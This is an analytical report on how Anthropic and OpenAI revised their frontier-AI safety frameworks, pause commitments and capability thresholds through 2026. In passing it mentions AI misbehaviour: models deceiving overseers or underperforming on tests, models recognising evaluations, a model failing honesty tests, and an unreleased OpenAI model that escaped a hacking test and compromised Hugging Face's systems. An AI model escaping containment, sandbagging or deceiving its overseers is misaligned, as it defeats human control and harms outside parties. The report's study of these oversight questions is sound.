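By spring 2025 Anthropic was approaching the first threshold that would require new safeguards. The threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic revised the policy twice that spring.

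On 31 March Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It replaced this with a commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the same update it defined a higher weapons threshold but left the ASL-4 safeguards for later.

On 14 May Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which until then had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model, though it still covered employees without such access.

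Anthropic said the weapons threat depended on large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats a model's restrictions, was more likely to give them that access than theft of the model's weights. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. But a single thief who published them would give large numbers of people unguarded access, so the argument depends on such thieves being rare.

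On 22 May, eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the weapons threshold. This was enough under version 2, although Anthropic had not established that the model did cross it. In the post that later announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

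The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also vetted users who needed exemptions, paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and tightened its security. The standard for deployment was somewhat easier to meet than the one set in 2023, which required expert testers to try thoroughly and fail to extract seriously dangerous help. By 2025 Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to extract such help consistently. This was probably a more honest standard, because nobody can promise that a filter will never fail.

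The threshold changed what Anthropic built. The company says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, and that some other developers have since adopted similar ones to guard against biological weapons. Anthropic acted before it had proof of danger, whereas British officials in 1931 turned down extra dust controls in asbestos spinning because they thought them unnecessary.

There is much less evidence that the threshold stopped anything. Anthropic's account mentions no paused training run or delayed release, and describes the cost of the safeguards as reasonable. A safety framework should work this way if a company prepares in time, but it also means the events of May 2025 did not test whether Anthropic would hold back a model it wanted to sell.

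The timing of the insider change suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic would have had trouble meeting the older security standard. Under the policy, if Anthropic could not meet the standard, it had to find interim measures of equal strength or, as a last resort, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable. If Anthropic could not have met the older standard, amending a footnote let it avoid these requirements.

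### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a complete rewrite. Earlier versions tied each threshold to safeguards that Anthropic itself had to have. For each threshold, the new version separately lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table leaves out the threshold for automated research.

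| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make new weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; propose policies for early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably including security against theft by states |
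| AI with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage | Publish its assessment of the models, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |

Anthropic expected to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, but did not guarantee it. It stated no such expectation for new weapons, where the two lists differ most. It wrote of the recommendations that, in general, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

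The introduction to version 2.2 had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. That sentence is gone. An appendix on competitors still contains a promise to delay development and deployment as needed, in two situations:

1. Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
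2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument for its own. Anthropic will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, so neither promise would apply to a model that crossed only a weapons threshold. Anthropic has also not committed to pausing when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. That situation worries Anthropic most, and it is the one in which a pause would set the company back the most.

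Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with two new duties. The first was to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, the behaviour of its models and public policy. Anthropic states that these are not hard commitments, but it reports on its progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

One of Anthropic's goals was to get better at finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with reward programmes it had run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. Finishing early is an achievement, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

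The second duty was to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must assess the overall danger and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a long chapter to the danger that a model might pursue aims of its own. The chapter includes Claude's review of the assessment and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

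Outside experts originally had to review a report only if it both covered a highly capable model and left out important information. Anthropic began trial reviews before the rule required any.

### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic has revised version 3 four times. On 2 April it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, retains the new wording that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer in cases outside the appendix. This is not a halt clause, because it names no condition that would oblige the company to stop. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

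The April revisions also strengthened outside checks. From 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could demand an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

On 26 May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team. The new version requires greater ability, because the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic also lowered the harm the weapon must be capable of causing, from a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19 to one comparable to it.

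Version 3.4 followed on 8 July and revised the research threshold again. It also restricted who inside the company could read a complete Risk Report. All staff with regular clearance had been entitled to one, but Anthropic now has to show it to at least 200 employees and can give the rest a lightly edited version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some details, but it now has to disclose every redaction in the public version.

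### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models.

Suppose Anthropic pauses for a year to protect its next model against theft by states. If two competitors release equally capable models that year without such protection, a hostile state can steal one of those. Anthropic has then given up a year of work and income without keeping a model that capable from the state.

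The reasoning is sound if competitors would continue unaffected, but they might not. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted others to act. Any developer can also justify continuing by saying that its competitors would, and if they all do, nobody stops. An asbestos exporter in 1996 could have defended selling to a dangerous factory by saying that Russia would otherwise supply it.

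The argument also does not explain why Anthropic had to remove the promise, since the exception in version 2 already covered reckless competitors. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A further reason is incentives. Williams and Freund explain that a company that must install very expensive safeguards or stop once it declares a threshold crossed has a motive not to declare it, and the public may then get a misleading picture of the danger. This motive is a serious problem for any limit that a producer measures for itself, including asbestos limits when factory owners counted their own fibres. Milder consequences make it easier for the company to be frank, but they also make the threshold matter less. The alternative is to let someone else do the measuring, and Anthropic writes that third parties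 should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

The events of 2025 fit this account. Although the evidence was uncertain, Anthropic treated the first weapons threshold as crossed when the safeguards were affordable and nearly ready. It expected the safeguards for later thresholds to cost far more. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

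Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but the thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade many people, and the American government was prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the ASL-4 safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. It rightly rejected this idea, saying it would have undermined the policy's intent.

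Anthropic had already warned in 2023 that safeguards for the higher levels might require research breakthroughs, and it had promised to pause in that case. By 2026 it had lost confidence that others would pause too, and it was no longer willing to promise to pause alone.

### Responses

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first and became more favourable after studying it. They think the loss of the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model under the old policy would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. They expect much less public reaction to a Risk Report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies release. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they consider the practical loss smaller than it looks.

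They compare three courses open to a company in Anthropic's position. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep the promise but use the exception, or drop the promise openly and offer something else. Using the exception would tempt the company to argue that its own model added little risk even when it added a lot. They prefer the third course because they value honesty about constraints over a commitment nobody will keep.

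They also describe a change in the starting point. Under version 2, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not follow. Under version 3, it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do so first or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements can lead to the same safeguards, but a company that did nothing remained bound by the stricter standard under version 2 and is bound only by the looser one under version 3.

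Williams and Freund note that existing protections stayed in place. They welcome the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to them. They also value Anthropic's new promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at similar cost. But Anthropic still assesses most of its own work, and they would have liked more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap goals. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

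People who had understood the pause to be binding were angrier. Some recalled Anthropic employees comparing the policy to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. Others said they had expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards over time, but not to remove the central promise, which had influenced people's career choices. They argued that a commitment a company can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient is only a statement of current plans.

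Defenders of the change replied that a new kind of policy was always likely to change a lot. They said supporters of such commitments had discussed exceptions for reckless competitors from early on, and had mainly hoped to prepare the way for regulation. According to Williams and Freund, even Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says the biggest change in that version is the move away from an implied promise to pause unilaterally.

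The texts support the objectors on what Anthropic originally promised. From September 2023 until October 2024, the commitment's only exception was for a global emergency, and Anthropic described it as part of a policy it was adopting "unilaterally". After that, the commitment depended on competitors' behaviour, but readers could easily have missed this condition because the promise was on the first page and the condition was in a footnote deep in the document.

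The texts give less support to the belief that the commitment was permanent. The rule against training or releasing a dangerous model never prevented Anthropic from changing that rule. Version 1 already allowed Anthropic to change the policy, provided it obtained board approval, consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and published the new text before it took effect. Anthropic followed a similar procedure in 2026.

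## Anthropic's research threshold and its release pause of November 2026

The two promises to delay that Anthropic kept in 2026 apply only to models it considers "highly capable", which it defines by a threshold for automated AI research. On 10 November 2026, shortly before it went public, the company declared that it had met this threshold. Twenty days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the training of the next one. Anthropic's policy does not list a halt among the consequences of meeting the threshold, and Amodei presented the delays as the company's own decision.

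### Double the rate of progress

If AI models did most of a developer's research, they might improve faster than people could check them, and the other dangerous capabilities could quickly follow. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human help. The threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for the ability to do AI research.

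Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, for which three things must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
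- Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

Double the rate means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples its computing power in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Gains multiply from year to year, so two such years bring

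9 × 9 = 81.

A year at double the rate therefore brings a gain of about 81-fold, not 18-fold. If computing power still only triples in that year, because AI cannot build data centres any faster, algorithms have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. AI would therefore have to triple the rate of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

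A technician can measure asbestos exposure by counting the fibres on a filter. Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. The company has to estimate that baseline, and the estimate it chooses can determine whether it has crossed the threshold.

### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

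In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less confident. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. With the policy's example figures, a factor of 1.97 gives a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2, and no existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two.

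METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR still thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR also published a broader assessment that day. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers in while preparing to go public. METR took no payment, though *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies give METR free use of their models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR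 concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On the company's main capability index, the estimate was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

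Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR still had better terms than Doll and Peto, who had promised Turner & Newall in the 1970s that they would publish nothing without its approval. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

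Anthropic's own assessment changed over the same weeks in the documents for its share offering. It filed the first, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that filing with two amendments and with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and safety.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
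|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed an acceleration in this way before; it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 9 November | System card | Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
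| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible. Anthropic based its determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because it covers expected as well as observed progress. This is sensible, since by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that produced it is already complete. The British limit of 2 fibres, by contrast, stayed in place for years because proof of its failure had to come from people who were already ill.

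But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to verify than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic would not let it publish. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public apparently learned of it from a risk disclosure for investors. A company that sells shares can face legal claims if it leaves an important risk out of such a document. That may have made Anthropic more forthcoming than its voluntary policy did.

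### What the policy required next

The threshold for automated research brings the most demanding set of plans in Anthropic's policy. The company undertakes to:

- carry out ambitious research projects to protect its models against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, looking for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or by AI systems;
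- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its public reward programmes;
- publish its findings in Risk Reports, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Anthropic can carry out all of these without halting its training, use or sale of more capable models. It had already declared in October that it had met the goal on jailbreaks.

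Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that even users backed by leading states will not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, and that the same is true of malicious insiders, including the chief executive. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. A developer following these recommendations would have to hold back any model for which it could not make these arguments. Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

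The remaining possibility was Anthropic's promise to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly has no close competitor. The November determination brought the company closer to the first condition, because Anthropic expected future models to deliver the acceleration. The second condition was probably not met. In the essay announcing the delays, Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can therefore cross its highest research threshold without a duty to stop if a competitor is close behind.

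Anthropic gave one assurance about full automation. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, the company said in its first amendment that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a policy update to preserve human control. The assurance could become a halt clause if Anthropic defines meaningful oversight and commits to stopping when that oversight is missing.

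### What Anthropic paused

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's product teams had stopped developing new features earlier in the year, and about 150 engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy. They could return to their previous work only after their teams met certain security criteria.

Amodei announced the measures in an essay on November 30. They affected different activities and had different conditions for ending, though news reports tended to describe them as a single six-week pause.

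| Activity | Measure | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No general release of new frontier models | When Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers; no date |
| Internal use | Limited staff use of one frontier model | After further testing and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Training | Pretraining of the next model moved from November to January | In January, or later if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress |
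| Supply to a customer | No change announced for existing models | – |

The release pause is open-ended. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause applies only to "general" release, so it may still allow limited launches to selected partners, which Axios says Anthropic and OpenAI have used. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay does not affect the availability of current models.

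The six-week minimum applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, or how reliably its models act as people intend. It did not stop its other research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and that dozens had already moved.

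Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company had repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built tightly controlled computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a new model in research to improve later ones. This is the only November measure that directly restricts how Anthropic uses AI to speed up AI research.

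### Policy or discretion

The delays may be connected to the threshold. Anthropic announced them within three weeks of the determination, and better security, monitoring and alignment are also what the policy calls for at that level. The managers who decided that the threshold had been met may well have delayed training for the same reasons.

Even so, Amodei described making a new decision rather than applying an existing rule. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard before it trained the next generation. He also wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The release pause had even less to do with automated research, because it concerned misuse classifiers, which guard against dangerous customers. The current policy leaves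 pauses like these to the company's discretion.

Anthropic's release pause in November 2026 was roughly what its 2023 promise would have required, although it had removed that promise nine months earlier. The company paused after judging that its models were becoming more capable than its safeguards could handle. This weakens the claim that a developer will never hold back a product it wants to sell. It does not show that a capability threshold forced the company to pause, because management chose the standard, judged that the company fell short of it, and will judge when it has caught up.

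The new shareholders could not easily have overruled that choice. Under the share offering, the founders hold a special class of stock with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Investors also did not seem to mind, since Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much a longer pause would hurt the company, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race.

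Some readers suspected that the delay had not changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the claim was so public that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. The transfer of more than 100 people also makes it less likely that the delay was entirely for show. But Anthropic has not published its training schedule, which would settle the question.

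### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a pause in release and a delay in training, but wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He distinguished slowing down to build safeguards from giving up the attempt to build more powerful AI. His reasons for not giving up were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he added, "we would stop". This is the broadest halt he offers, but only a change in Anthropic's own beliefs would trigger it.

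The essay followed one of 12 September in which he called on the industry to slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. In the September essay he proposed that companies give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step. By late November its embedded evaluators were METR, the consultancy Accenture, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

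The second essay outlines a law that would require companies to submit to outside testing, admit embedded evaluators, and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A government agency could block any release or internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies devote to AI research, but he prefers blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for developing the safeguards.

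Amodei is asking for an authority that could stop his own company, whereas the asbestos exporters offered voluntary controls as an alternative to a ban and, in Canada's case, opposed even an international duty to warn importers. Until a law creates that authority, though, Anthropic can end its pause whenever it likes.

### Replies

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on 18 November, after the determination but before Amodei announced the pause. The piece promoted a statement whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark. Tegmark accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute also pointed out that, according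 to the share-offering documents, Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called on Anthropic to stop the drive for recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for a law that would also bind its competitors.

The November measures do not satisfy that demand, because AI still helps with Anthropic's research. Tegmark's charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it sounds, since someone can sincerely believe a technology is dangerous and still want to be the one who develops it. But the commercial motive is still a serious problem, because a company whose business depends on faster AI research has a strong interest in finding its safeguards adequate.

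The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had drawn a similar conclusion about the business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the company to mean that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, and that it would not slow down on its own apart from admitting evaluators. A month later it did slow down on its own, at least briefly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported Amodei's view that federal law should let states go further and should leave companies liable for harm. But he rejected the strategy of leading the field in order to raise its standards, arguing that it encourages other companies to race as well. He considers even the standards Anthropic sets woefully inadequate.

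In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the forecasting model slightly underestimated the effect. Other research continues during those six weeks, so most of the progress still takes place. A 14-day wait before using each new model for research would achieve more if Anthropic kept it up, because the delay would recur with every model. He estimated that it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The forecasts are uncertain, but the ranking of the measures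 is more robust than the exact numbers.

Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. Because that is far longer than America's lead over China, it will require an international agreement. An early pause would provide more time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed, companies would resume development as slowly as they could without the United States losing to China.

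Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Under that condition, Anthropic can postpone a training run by six weeks on its own, but a general halt has to wait for a treaty that nobody has yet negotiated.

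## OpenAI's thresholds and the models it shelved and released

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. OpenAI still had a halt clause that August, when its tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to break into many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that capable until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra and released the model on 3 September. By the end of the month it had cancelled the next version, which had done badly in tests of honesty and obedience.

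### The High and Critical levels

The framework covers severe harm, by which OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three capabilities and sets two thresholds for each.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological agent without human help |
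| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI has to protect a High model against theft while developing it. If the model is High in biology or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A High cyber model also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. For High self-improvement, the framework requires only the protection against theft.

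The halt clause applies at the Critical level and covers training as well as release. OpenAI can resume development once it has specified the safeguards a Critical model needs, but those safeguards must then be working throughout development. This is stricter than the asbestos exporters' supply clause, which an action plan could satisfy, but OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending the halt. The 2025 text lists detailed security controls for High models and none for Critical ones.

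For self-improvement, the halt would come late. One sign of a Critical model is that OpenAI produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. The framework's example is four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Anthropic's research threshold is double the normal rate of progress. The baselines differ, but a company could pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's fivefold speedup. OpenAI's other sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, might appear before that speedup.

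OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. It puts some other worrying abilities into "Research Categories", which have no thresholds. These include deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people who oversee the model. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked capability, OpenAI has to make the case that its safeguards would work even if the model behaved in these ways.

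### Who decides

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's advice, since the group has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

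In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) analysed what the framework demands, encourages and merely allows. They found that it asks OpenAI to test for only a small minority of AI risks, encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capabilities, and allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous ones. The wording supports the last finding, since it lets the chief executive accept "any residual risks", including large ones. The framework's only check on that power is the board, which is part of the company. However, an analysis of the text can show only what OpenAI is free to do, and the company may still follow rules that it could legally ignore.

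The standard is also vague. Before release, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this phrase would fit any level of danger and doesn't specify how much assurance is enough. If the advisory group thought that a model had a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, nothing in the framework would tell the group whether that was acceptable. By contrast, when British hygienists set their asbestos limit in 1968, they stated that they would accept fibrosis in 1% of workers, which gave the unions a specific figure to object to.

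### If a competitor goes first

OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then lower its own safeguards only if it:

- judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

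These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's former exception, which did not require Anthropic to stay ahead of the competitor. But they still tie the minimum level of protection to the least careful company. If a rival releases a model with almost no protection, OpenAI can satisfy the last condition by providing only slightly more. The first condition is then the real limit, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

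When the advisory group considers whether safeguards are sufficient, it also takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework requires a public acknowledgement when OpenAI lowers a requirement, but not when the group decides that this existing risk makes a requirement easier to meet. OpenAI did not rely on the competitor clause when it argued that Astra was safe to release.

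### Changes from the 2023 version

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023. Under that version, it rated a model's risk both before and after adding safeguards. It later stopped repeating the capability tests on the protected model, calling that approach flawed. A model that has learned to refuse will do badly in such a test, even if a determined user could get round the refusals. Since 2025 OpenAI has had to assess each safeguard separately and set out the results in a report.

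The 2025 revision introduced the competitor clause. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its work, and gave less priority to safety drills. It paid much more attention to misbehaviour by the model itself, which had received a single sentence in 2023. OpenAI split up the old "model autonomy" category, and only self-improvement kept thresholds. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories, partly because outsiders cannot study them fully without classified information.

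OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed solutions from society as a whole. It still prohibited political manipulation in its usage rules, which can lead it to ban a customer but not to withhold a model.

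### Astra reaches the Critical level

In July 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model escaped during a test of its hacking ability and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI restricted its research computers and stopped some training. Astra was not involved, but a few weeks later its own tests revealed a separate problem.

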